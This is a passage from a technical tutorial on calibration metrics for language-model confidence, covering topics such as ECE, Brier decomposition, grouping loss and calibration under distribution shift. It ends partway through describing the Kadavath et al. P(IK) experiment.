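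With equal-count bins, this is the average gap. For the 20 invented answers it is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05)/5 = 0.11. The equal-width bins give 0.127 for the same answers.

Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them:

RMS error = √( Σ (nₖ/N) × (yₖ − xₖ)² ).

The RMS error in this example is 0.13. Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight, so the RMS error exceeds the ECE whenever the gaps differ in size. Kadavath and colleagues consider the RMS error better founded in theory but note that fewer papers report it. Some papers also report the largest gap, called the maximum calibration error, which is 0.25 here.

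The Brier score needs no bins. If pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − cᵢ)².

A right answer with confidence 0.98 adds (0.98 − 1)² = 0.0004 to the sum, and a wrong answer with confidence 0.86 adds (0.86 − 0)² ≈ 0.74. The average over the 20 answers is 0.186.

AUROC needs no bins either. Pair every right answer with every wrong one and count the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

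AUROC = (pairs in the correct order + ½ × ties) / (all pairs).

Pairing each of the 12 right answers with each of the 8 wrong ones gives 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 77 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so if the model halved every confidence, it would still be 0.80, but the ECE would rise from 0.11 to 0.255.

### Splitting the Brier score

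The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and a classic formula separates them. Let b be the *base rate*, the fraction of all answers that are right. Then

Brier score = Σ (nₖ/N)(yₖ − xₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(yₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error, which equals the square of the RMS error. The second term, *resolution*, measures how far the bins' success rates spread out around the base rate. It has a minus sign because more spread is better. The last term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the base rate.

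For the 20 answers, b = 0.6 and the formula gives 0.0175 − 0.065 + 0.24 = 0.1925. The actual Brier score is 0.186. The two differ slightly because the formula is exact only if every answer in a bin has the same confidence, and here the confidences within each bin vary. Answers in a bin often have the same stated confidence, since models tend to use round numbers, but probabilities computed from tokens are rarely identical.

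The uncertainty term b(1 − b) is also the Brier score you get by giving every answer a confidence equal to the base rate b. With a base rate of 0.6, that score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The invented model's score of 0.186 is 23% lower, so its confidence contains useful information about individual answers.

Even forecasts from a world-leading system can fail this comparison. Dimitriadis and colleagues scored several kinds of rain forecast for Niamey, where the base-rate score was 0.244. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored 0.266, while a purely statistical forecast scored 0.206. The European Centre's forecasts did separate wet days from dry ones, which lowered their score by 0.044, but poor calibration raised it by 0.066. They therefore contained useful information that recalibration could have recovered, although the overall score alone doesn't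 show this.

Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, because the base-rate score, b(1 − b), changes with the difficulty of the questions. A score of 0.09 only matches the base-rate score if a model gets 90% of questions right, but it is very good if the model gets half of them right. The base-rate score equals the familiar benchmark of 0.25 only when half of the answers are right.

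### A model that is always wrong

A model that gets every question wrong still has a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score, both 0, if it gives every answer a confidence of 0. Its plot has a single point at (0, 0), exactly on the line.

This nearly happened in the 2022 study, where Kadavath and colleagues had models of several sizes judge their own answers to arithmetic questions, school maths problems and programming tasks. The smaller models got almost every question wrong, and the researchers point out that these models were well calibrated only because their predictions were trivial. They also warn that Brier scores on these tasks don't improve with model size as one might expect, since a small model can get a very low (good) score by giving every answer a P(True) near 0.

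A low Brier score can be no better than b(1 − b), the score a model would get by giving every answer the base rate b. Suppose a model gets 2% of questions right and gives every answer 0.02. Its Brier score is 0.0196, about a tenth of the score from the 20 invented answers. But b(1 − b) is also 0.0196, so the model has done no better than the base rate. Its resolution is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. The same can happen on easy questions, if a model is right 98% of the time and gives every answer 0.98.

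A model that gets nearly every question wrong and reports a confidence of 0.02 on each answer is still more useful than one that fails with a confidence of 0.9, because a user who sees 0.02 every time will look elsewhere for help. But the first model's low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show that its confidence will rise appropriately on questions it can answer.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

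Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, with confidences spread evenly between 0.65 and 0.75. In ten equal-count bins, each bin has only ten answers, so its fraction correct has a standard error of about √(0.7 × 0.3/10) = 0.145. For a roughly bell-shaped error, the average distance from the true value is about 0.8 standard errors, so the average gap between confidence and the fraction correct is about 0.8 × 0.145 = 0.12.

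So this model will have an ECE of about 0.12 on average, even though it is perfectly calibrated. In roughly one test in twenty, its ECE will exceed 0.16. Averaging over the bins doesn't remove this error, because ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so gaps above the line don't cancel gaps below it. With 10,000 answers instead of 100, the ECE would average about 0.012.

A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences as the 20 invented answers would have an average ECE of about 0.16 in bins of four, which is higher than the observed 0.11. The plot therefore contains no real evidence of miscalibration, even though it looked like mild overconfidence.

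Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) studied this bias in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the confidences and success rates of ten image classifiers, then used those curves to generate artificial answers with a known calibration error, so they could compare each method's estimate with the true value. The standard method, with 15 equal-width bins, was most biased when the model was perfectly calibrated. Equal-count bins were consistently less biased. Most of an image classifier's confidences are near 1, so the lower equal-width bins are almost empty. The same will happen with language models that mostly report 0.9 or more.

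Adding bins doesn't always help, because narrow bins contain few answers and add noise. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel, so binned ECE can be too low as well as too high. Roelofs and colleagues recommend two corrections. One estimates the bias in each bin and subtracts it. The other, called a sweep, starts with two equal-count bins and keeps adding bins for as long as the fraction correct never falls from one bin to the next. Subtracting the bias worked better for perfectly calibrated models, and the sweep worked better for miscalibrated ones. When the researchers used calibration error to pick a recalibration method for each of the ten classifiers, measuring the error with the sweep led them to the best method in seven cases, while measuring it the standard way did so in only three.

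No correction makes up for having too few answers. In a simulation with confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Roelofs and colleagues found that they needed more than 10,000 answers to detect a calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%. Many tests of language models on a new subject have a few hundred questions, so they can reveal serious miscalibration but can't establish that a model's confidence is accurate to within a few percentage points.

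### Error bars

Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, proposed drawing this chance variation on the plot itself ("reliability diagram" is another name for a calibration plot). Their *consistency bars* indicate where each point would probably fall if the confidences were correct. A simple version works as follows:

1. Keep the model's confidences and discard the grades.
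2. Mark each answer right or wrong at random, with its confidence as the probability of "right".
3. Calculate the fraction correct in each bin.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and, for each bin, draw a bar covering the middle 90% of the results.

A point outside its bar is hard to explain by chance. The largest gap in the invented data was in the third bin, where the mean confidence was 0.75 and two of four answers were right. A calibrated model would get two or fewer of those four right about 26% of the time, so the point is well inside its bar. If the bin had held 100 answers, the bar would have run from about 0.68 to 0.82, and getting only half of them right would have been strong evidence of overconfidence.

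A *confidence interval* is a bar drawn around the observed point instead of the line, and it covers the success rates that are compatible with the data. For two right answers out of four, a 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.85. This range includes 0.75 but also 0.2, so showing it helps prevent the common mistake of treating a point inside its consistency bar as proof of calibration.

Both kinds of bar assume the answers are independent. If a test has 100 questions made from ten templates, the bars will be too narrow, for the same reason that the simple standard error was too small for related questions. Many points slightly outside their bars might then reflect the choice of templates rather than the model's calibration.

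On a plot with ten bins and 90% bars, an average of one point will fall outside its bar by chance. A single stray point is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, but several neighboring points on the same side of the line are much stronger evidence.

### Plots without hand-picked bins

Even with error bars, the choice of bins is arbitrary. Dimitriadis and colleagues instead determine the bins from the data, assuming that the success rate never falls as confidence rises. Their algorithm starts with every answer in its own group, in order of confidence. Whenever a group has a lower fraction correct than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two, until the fractions never decrease.

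On the 20 invented answers the algorithm produces five groups:

| Confidences in the group | Right answers | Fraction correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.25 | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
| 0.38 to 0.52 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.58 to 0.77 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0.78 to 0.86 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 0.88 to 0.98 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |

This method doesn't require choosing the number of groups or their edges, so two researchers with the same data will draw the same plot. It also splits the Brier score exactly. The calibration term is the amount the score falls when you replace each confidence with its group's fraction correct, and the split for these data is 0.040 − 0.094 + 0.240 = 0.186. Dimitriadis and colleagues also provide consistency bands and confidence bands for the curve.

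The method leaves some noise, since the lowest group's success rate of 0 comes from only two answers. It also can't show a real fall in accuracy at high confidence, because it merges any such fall into a flat stretch. Using it alone would be a mistake if you suspect that a model is wrong most often when it is most confident.

Binning can also turn tiny changes in confidence into large changes in ECE. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half of its answers are right, so the ECE is 0. If the confidence of the right answers falls to 0.499 and that of the wrong ones rises to 0.501, a bin edge at 0.5 separates the two groups, and the ECE jumps to about 0.5. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, fix this by averaging each answer with its neighbors, giving the nearest ones the most weight, before they compute the calibration error. The right and wrong answers near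 0.5 then still cancel, so the smoothed error stays near 0. They draw the plot from the same smoothed data, so it agrees with the computed error.

The width of the neighborhood replaces bin width. Błasiok and Nakkiran's method sets this width automatically, but in the study of base and chat models described earlier, Nakkiran and colleagues fixed it at 0.05. This makes the result comparable with ordinary ECE from bins of that width but slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists speed and smoothness among the method's advantages and a more complicated definition among its drawbacks.

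The sudden jumps may not matter much for real models. In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) compared binned ECE with their own smoothed version on trained image classifiers and found that the two stayed close. Jumps are more likely for stated confidence, where hundreds of answers can share a value such as 0.9 that lies exactly on a bin edge. The simplest remedy in that case is to give each stated value its own bin.

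*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) argues that binning and smoothing both force a trade-off, because wider groups reduce noise but hide detail. The paper plots a running total instead. Taking the answers in order of confidence, it adds each answer's outcome minus its confidence, divided by the total number of answers. For the 20 invented answers, the running total is −0.01 after four answers, −0.03 after eight, −0.08 after twelve, −0.10 after sixteen and −0.09 at the end. A calibrated model gives a nearly flat curve. A downward slope means overconfidence in that range, and its steepness equals the gap between confidence and accuracy. Between the eighth answer and the twelfth, for example, the total falls by 0.05 over a fifth of the data, which is a gap of 0.25. The final value, −0.09, is accuracy (0.60) minus mean confidence (0.69). Readers have to judge slopes,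 however, which most people find less natural than comparing points with a line.

### Grouping by confidence or by success rate

All of these plots group answers by confidence. A developer who has sampled each question many times can also group the questions by sampled success rate and calculate the mean confidence in each group. This can reverse the conclusion, even though it seems like the same comparison.

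Take 100 invented questions. To keep sampling noise out of the example, suppose the developer knows each success rate exactly. The table counts the questions with each combination of confidence and success rate:

| | Success rate 0.2 | Success rate 0.5 | Success rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Confidence 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Confidence 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Grouping the questions by confidence gives different results from grouping them by success rate. The model gives 30 questions a confidence of 0.8, of which 10 have a success rate of 0.5 and 20 have a success rate of 0.8. Their mean success rate is (10 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.8)/30 = 0.7, so the model is overconfident when its confidence is high. There are also 30 questions with a success rate of 0.8, and the model gives 10 of them a confidence of 0.5 and 20 a confidence of 0.8. Their mean confidence is also 0.7,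 so the model looks underconfident on the questions it answers best. The results reverse at the low end. Questions with a confidence of 0.2 succeed 30% of the time, which looks underconfident, while questions with a success rate of 0.2 have a mean confidence of 0.3, which looks overconfident.

Psychologists studying people's confidence reached opposite conclusions depending on how they grouped the judgments. They found underconfidence when they grouped by objective probability and overconfidence when they grouped by stated probability. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error in judgment can produce both patterns. If a person's confidence is the correct probability plus some noise, the highest confidences will include many that the noise pushed up, so the success rate in that group is lower than the confidence. But among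 the questions with the highest success rates, noise can push confidence down much further than up, so the average confidence is lower than the success rate.

Grouping answers by confidence is the right choice for deciding whether to trust an answer. A user who sees a confidence of 0.8 wants to know how often answers with that confidence are right, which in the example is 70% of the time. The user can't look up the question's success rate, and wouldn't need the model's confidence if they could.

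Grouping questions by success rate can make a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose a developer recalibrates the model in the table by changing 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.3. Answers with confidence 0.7 are now right 70% of the time, and the other two confidence levels also match their accuracy. But the questions with a success rate of 0.8 have a mean confidence of 0.63, because the model can't fully distinguish them from harder ones. That is a limit on discrimination, not an error in calibration. Grouping alone can therefore produce some of the "hard-easy effect", in which models look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

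Sampling noise adds to the distortion. With one sample per question, every sampled success rate is 0 or 1. A model that correctly gives 0.6 confidence to every question looks underconfident on the questions it happened to get right and overconfident on the rest. Grouping by confidence avoids this because the chance errors in the sampled rates average out within each group.

Grouping by outcome is still a good way to look at discrimination. Kadavath and colleagues drew separate bar charts of P(True) for right and wrong answers. The less the charts overlap, the better P(True) separates the two groups. In one test, the prompt contained the same six worked examples for every task, instead of examples from that task. The largest model's P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones noticeably, but it was above 0.5 for almost all of the arithmetic answers, so a user who took those probabilities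 at face value would accept nearly all of them.

Noise that is as likely to raise confidence as to lower it can't explain every kind of overconfidence. In the 100-question example, mean confidence and mean success rate are both 0.5. But if a model's mean confidence is 0.9 and its accuracy is 0.6 over a large test, it is overconfident by 0.3 on average, however the answers are grouped.

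## Why a match on familiar questions can fail on new ones

A calibration plot averages over the questions in one test, so it can't show how well confidence matches accuracy on other kinds of question. Suppose two P(IK) layers output the same number for every trivia question, but on programming tasks one outputs the model's true chance of success and the other always outputs 0.9. Their trivia plots are identical however many questions the test has, so a developer can't use trivia to find out which layer to trust on programming tasks.

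Specialists often limit their claims in this way. Silva Filho and colleagues, for example, restrict their survey to classifiers used in the same setting where they were calibrated, apart from changes in base rates or in how much each kind of error matters.

To make the argument exact, let r(x) be the model's success rate on question x, s(x) its confidence before answering, and P the distribution of familiar questions. In-distribution calibration means

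E[r(x) | s(x) = v] = v under P, for every v.

In words, the familiar questions with confidence v have an *average* success rate of v. The condition doesn't require s(x) = r(x) on any single question. (For confidence given after answering, let x stand for the question and the answer together, and r(x) for the chance that such an answer is right.)

Now replace P with a new distribution Q, in which question x has probability q(x). The height of the plot at confidence v becomes

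Σ q(x) r(x) / Σ q(x),

where both sums run over the questions with s(x) = v. This height depends on how common each question is, how often the model gets it right, and which questions receive confidence v. A change in any of these can move the point off the line.

### Three ways for the match to break

The simplest reason a match can fail is that the mix of questions changes. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 to two types of question, and gets 95% of type A and 65% of type B right. A familiar test has equal numbers of each, so the success rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.80, and the point lies on the plot's diagonal. If 90% of the questions in a new set are type B, the same model's success rate falls to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.68, which makes it overconfident by 0.12.

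| Share of type B | Confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The success rate on questions that look the same can also change. Suppose a developer fits a P(IK) layer to a model that can search the web, then turns search off. Given the same question about a local election, the layer still outputs 0.9, but the model now answers correctly only one time in five. Changing the model or prompt used to generate answers can have the same effect. If the layer's input doesn't reflect the change, no function of that input can adjust for it. Statisticians call a change in the mix of questions alone *covariate shift*, and a change in the success rates *concept shift*.

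Finally, the confidence itself can go wrong on unfamiliar input. Training on familiar questions constrains s(x) only on similar questions, and its values elsewhere are a side effect of that training. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits and then showed them pictures of letters. Most of the methods they tested gave high confidence, even though no digit could be the right answer. Confidence can also fall sharply, as P(IK) trained on trivia did on the story passages in the LAMBADA test (see the next section). A fall in average confidence isn't necessarily an error, though, because the new questions may be harder for the model.

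Real changes often combine all three. A move from trivia to programming changes the questions, probably the prompt, and possibly how the confidence layer responds to its input. If calibration is poor on the new questions, a single plot can't show which of these changes caused it.

### Grouping loss

In the type A/type B example, the confidence is wrong by 0.15 on every question, but the errors cancel in the familiar test. *Beyond calibration: estimating the grouping loss of modern neural networks* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2023) gives a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, and 60% of them have cancer. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everybody has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

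*Grouping loss* measures this hidden variation. Let m(x) be the average success rate of all questions that get the same confidence as x. The expected Brier score then splits into three parts:

E[(s − c)²] = E[(s − m)²] + E[(m − r)²] + E[r(1 − r)],

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. E[(s − m)²] is the calibration loss, which a calibration plot can reveal. E[(m − r)²] is the grouping loss, which stays hidden. E[r(1 − r)] is the irreducible loss. It comes from the randomness of the answers and would remain even if the confidence were correct on every question.

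The split shows what happens when the mix changes:

| Share of type B | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.1600 |
| 90% | 0.0144 | 0.0081 | 0.2095 | 0.2320 |

The calibration and grouping losses add up to 0.0225 in both rows because the confidence is off by 0.15 on every question. The new mix only makes part of that existing error visible on the plot.

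Grouping loss is hard to measure because r(x) is usually unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use half of the answers at each confidence level to find groups with different success rates, then compare those groups' success rates on the other half, correcting for chance differences. If answers with confidence 0.7 split into two equal groups with success rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss at that level is at least 0.1² = 0.01. It may be larger, since success rates can also vary within each group. With language models, a developer can also estimate r(x) directly by sampling many answers to each question, at least for confidence given before answering.

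The researchers tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, but most networks had a substantial amount on 30,000 paintings, toys, origami figures and other renditions of the same kinds of object. They also fine-tuned a language model called BART to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, using five of the ten topics in a Yahoo Answers dataset. They found evidence of grouping loss on the five unseen topics but not on the five used for fine-tuning. So a developer who finds no hidden variation on familiar questions may still find it on new ones.

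Recalibrating with a single formula can't separate the two types, because it gives every answer at 0.8 confidence the same new value. In these experiments, the recalibrated networks still had grouping loss.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same problem in language models that write their own answers. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how consistent its repeated answers were. The overall calibration curve was close to the line. But calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people, very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people, and worse for less famous people. Using the overall curve to judge answers about Indian scientists would have been the type A/type B mistake.

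### When reweighting is enough

Some conditions do guarantee that calibration carries over, or at least let a developer calculate how far it will fail. The most direct case is a change in the mix when the developer knows the new mix and the success rates stay the same. Each familiar answer then gets a weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

which is how much more common its question is in the new set than in the old one. In the example, type A goes from 50% to 10% of the questions, so its weight is 0.2, and type B goes from 50% to 90%, so its weight is 1.8. If the familiar test has 100 answers of each type at confidence 0.8, with 95 and 65 right, the weighted success rate is

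(0.2 × 95 + 1.8 × 65) / (0.2 × 100 + 1.8 × 100) = 0.68.

That is the correct rate for the new set, and the developer found it without grading any new answers. *HappyMap* (2023) describes this kind of reweighting as a common tool for studying covariate shift.

The method works only if the two sets overlap. If 1% of the familiar answers are type B, a test of 200 has only two of them. Each gets a weight of 90, so together they make up 90% of the total weight. If the familiar set has no examples of a new type, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and the method fails. A developer can check overlap without grading any answers, by training a program to tell familiar questions from new ones. If the program is nearly always right, the sets overlap very little. Trivia and programming tasks would fail this check, while trivia about famous people and trivia about obscure people might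 pass.

Checking that success rates have stayed the same is harder. New tools or prompts can change them without changing the questions, so the only way to detect the change is to grade new answers.

### Calibration within many groups

A developer has to redo the reweighting for every new mix. *Multicalibration* is an attempt to prepare for many mixes in advance. It requires confidence to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups of questions, such as questions about science, questions about Asia and questions with long answers. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, give a condition that reads as follows in the notation used here:

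E[(c − s(x)) h(x) | s(x)] = 0, for every h in a set H.

For an ordinary group, h(x) is 1 for members and 0 for everything else. The type A/type B model violates the condition when h marks type B, because its confidence there is 0.15 too high. To satisfy the condition for both types, the model would have to give 0.95 to type A and 0.65 to type B. Its confidence would then match its success rate in any mix of the two.

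The function h can also take values other than 0 and 1, which connects multicalibration to reweighting. If H includes the weight w(x), a model that is multicalibrated on the old questions stays calibrated on the new ones, as long as success rates don't change. Wu and colleagues credit this result to Kim and colleagues. The result holds because the average error at confidence v in the new set is proportional to the *weighted* average error at v in the old set, which multicalibration makes zero.

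The developer doesn't have to know w(x) beforehand, as long as it is in H. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) relaxes this condition by proving that a good approximation to w(x) is enough. It also reports that in recent work, multicalibrated predictors did as well as standard reweighting and often better.

Multicalibration requires a lot of data. Ten separate groups and ten confidence levels make 100 combinations, so collecting 100 graded answers for each takes 10,000 answers. Even then, the measured success rate for a single combination can have a standard error of 0.05. Multicalibration also can't ensure calibration for a group with no examples. A P(IK) layer could be calibrated within every category of trivia and still be badly miscalibrated on code.

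Chen and colleagues tried a related, practical method. They used the model's internal representation of each question to sort questions into eight groups, then fitted a separate recalibration formula for each group. For LLaMA-7B on questions about who composed a piece of music, ordinary recalibration reduced the calibration loss from 0.256 to 0.002, but the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.047 to 0.088. With a formula for each group, the estimated grouping loss fell to 0.009. Ordinary recalibration can raise the grouping loss because the kind of formula they fitted may merge several confidence values into one, so the questions that share a confidence value become more varied.

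This supports using separate formulas for different kinds of entity, such as famous and obscure composers. It doesn't show that the same groups would work for a new subject, since the researchers fitted and tested the formulas on the same kinds of question. In additional tests on open-ended questions, their method did no better than ordinary recalibration.

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to concept shift by letting h depend on the outcome as well as the question. This requirement is much stronger. If the set includes h(x, c) = c, only a model that predicts every outcome with certainty can meet it, which is impossible when answers are partly random. The developer therefore has to decide in advance which changes in success rates to guard against. The guarantee is also weaker, because it is only that under any of those changes, no formula applied to the confidence alone could improve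 the model's predictions much.

### Calibration in several domains

A developer who doesn't know which groups matter may still have data from several distinct sources, or *domains*. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes using calibration in every domain as a sign that a model will work in a new one. For example, a diagnostic model might give a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the model can look perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. But the same score corresponds to a different illness rate in each hospital, so there's little reason to expect it to correspond to 90% in a third.

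If the model is calibrated in each hospital, it is also calibrated in any mixture of their patients. Extending this to populations that aren't such mixtures takes stronger assumptions. Wald and colleagues distinguish features with a stable relation to the outcome from *spurious* ones, whose relation to it changes between domains. An infection visible on a chest X-ray might be a stable sign of disease, while a mark that a technician put on the film might predict disease in only one hospital.

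They prove that calibration across enough domains forces a model to ignore the spurious features. The proof for classifiers assumes a linear model, normally distributed features and unlimited data. The domains must also differ enough from one another, and there must be more than twice as many domains as spurious features, so ten spurious features would require at least 21 domains. A language model's internal activations typically have thousands of dimensions, so calibration on trivia, maths and law probably wouldn't come close to meeting this requirement, even if the other assumptions held. The researchers treat the theorem more as a motivation than as a full justification for using the method in practice.

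In their experiments, fine-tuning a standard classifier for calibration across the training hospitals raised its accuracy from 67% to 76% on tissue images from a hospital absent from training. In land-use classification from satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region rose from 33% to 44%. These results show that the training made the models more accurate in new places, but they don't directly show that the models' confidence was calibrated there.

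*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) derives a bound which implies that a recalibration formula that works in every training domain is likely to work in a new domain that resembles a mixture of them. A new trivia collection fits that condition better than a first set of programming questions.

### What happened to image and text classifiers

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what was, to their knowledge, the first large-scale comparison of how well methods for measuring uncertainty work when the data changes. They corrupted images from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. In an advertising dataset called Criteo, they replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones. They compared ordinary networks with several alternatives, including *ensembles*, which average the predictions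 of ten separately trained networks, and *temperature scaling*. Temperature scaling recalibrates a classifier by applying the temperature formula described earlier to its probabilities, with T chosen on graded familiar examples.

The table gives the median ECE over the altered versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in parentheses:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
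|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.037 (0.110) |
| ImageNet | 0.102 (0.164) | 0.072 (0.129) | 0.032 (0.053) |
| Criteo | 0.097 (0.135) | 0.113 (0.149) | 0.100 (0.141) |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original test images, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose considerably as the images became more corrupted. It still gave better calibration than the ordinary network on images, but on the advertising data it was worse than no recalibration. A correction that fits familiar data can therefore make calibration worse on other data.

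For text, the researchers trained a classifier on ten of the twenty topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then tested it on posts about the other ten. None of its labels was right for these posts, so an ideal classifier would have become much less certain. Temperature scaling didn't appear to increase uncertainty significantly. Only ensembles were consistently more uncertain on the new topics. The researchers concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually lead to better calibration after a shift.

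Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) revised that conclusion in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Calibration still got worse as images became more corrupted, but more slowly in some newer families. Larger models tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but better calibrated on shifted ones. The models that were best calibrated on familiar images also tended to be the best calibrated on several sets of unfamiliar ones.

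The two studies are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared ways of getting confidence from one kind of network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different kinds of network. A good calibration plot on familiar data may therefore be a reasonable guide for choosing between two models but a poor one for choosing between two recalibration formulas. Even when comparing models, the plot only suggests which one will do better, and that model can still be seriously overconfident.

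The image corruptions in both studies were largely artificial, so Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, focused on realistic changes, such as new hospitals, scanners and locations. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated after a shift than networks trained from scratch, and ensembles also helped. For single networks, the most effective recalibration method was to add a few unrelated pictures of textures to the data used to fit the formula. But improving calibration after a shift often made it worse on familiar data, so someone who picks a method by its calibration plot on familiar data can end up with the one that works less well on new data.

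### Can calibration transfer without a guarantee?

The two imaginary P(IK) layers at the start of this section show that calibration on trivia doesn't entail calibration on code, but not that it is unlikely to carry over. One can construct similar examples for accuracy, or for almost any generalization from experience, and many of those generalizations are true. Training is also more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the trivia data than others. A large pretrained model may have similar internal activity whenever it recalls something it met often in training, whatever the subject. A confidence layer that relies on this activity could work well beyond trivia.

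This reply is logically sound, and some results with language models support it. Finlay and colleagues trained models on maths problems to give calibrated confidence before and after reasoning. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on TriviaQA, their method had the lowest ECE and Brier score of the training methods they compared. The lowest error of several methods can still be large, so this is better evidence that the improvement carried over to new questions than that the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

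The stronger claim, that calibration transfers to new kinds of questions in general, depends more on how many kinds are tested than on how many questions. A test with 10,000 programming tasks can measure calibration on programming very precisely, but it is only one case of transfer. Suppose confidence trained on trivia stays calibrated on all five new subjects tested. If it failed on 45% of subjects overall, it would pass all five about 5% of the time, so a failure rate that high is hard to rule out. With fourteen passes out of fourteen, the failure rate that gives the same 5% chance falls to about 19%. Both figures assume that the next subject resembles those tested, and success on five varieties of trivia would be weak evidence about code.

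The tests also have to be ones a model could fail. A model that gets nearly everything wrong in a new subject and always reports confidence near 0 will pass, but this says little about whether its calibration carries over to new subjects. A convincing set of subjects would include some where the model does well and some where it does badly, with questions of varying difficulty in each. Researchers would choose the subjects before looking at any results, keep the prompt and tools fixed, and plot the main subgroups separately so that overconfidence in one can't cancel underconfidence in another. They would also leave the confidence numbers unadjusted, because rescaling them with graded answers from the new subject would test the rescaling instead of the model's original calibration.

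If researchers could also identify what a confidence layer responds to, they could predict which subjects it will fail on and then check. Several correct predictions, including predictions of failure, would justify more trust in the layer's confidence on an untested subject than the same number of good calibration plots with no explanation.

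## An experiment: confidence trained on trivia, tested on arithmetic, stories and code

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict their own success on trivia questions, then checked the predictions on arithmetic, story passages, programming and maths word problems. On some new tasks the predictions separated questions the model could answer from ones it couldn't, but the probabilities usually didn't match how often the model was right. Later tests of whether trained confidence carries over to new kinds of question mostly follow the same design.

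### Training on trivia alone

The researchers used four base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model and its added P(IK) layer only on TriviaQA questions, and read P(IK) at the last token of the question. In each training example, ten solved trivia questions came before the real one.

They tested the trained models on five kinds of question:

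| Test | What the model had to do | What came before the question |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | Answer a trivia question | Ten solved trivia questions |
| Mixed arithmetic | Solve problems ranging from 4 plus 9 to 423 times 740 | Ten solved problems |
| LAMBADA | Guess the missing word of a story passage | Ten completed passages |
| Python functions | Write a function that passes a test | The earlier part of the program file |
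| GSM8k | Solve a school maths word problem | Ten problems solved with written reasoning |

The Python tasks came from real projects on GitHub. The researchers kept 8,000 functions that the projects' own tests covered well, and set aside 2,000 of them to evaluate the models. GSM8k was so hard for these models that the researchers ran only the largest one on it.

The prompt changed along with the subject, most of all for Python. During training, the P(IK) layer always received ten trivia questions and then an eleventh. In the Python test, it received part of a program file. Inaccurate confidence on Python could therefore come from the unfamiliar prompt as well as the unfamiliar subject.

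The researchers also trained a second version on trivia, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python together, so only GSM8k is out-of-distribution for it. Its results on the other four tasks show how well P(IK) works when a developer can train on the task, so they aren't evidence of transfer.

### Separation without the right scale

For the 52-billion-parameter model, Kadavath and colleagues report these scores:

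| Test | AUROC after trivia only | AUROC after all tasks but GSM8k | Brier score after trivia only | Brier score after all tasks but GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
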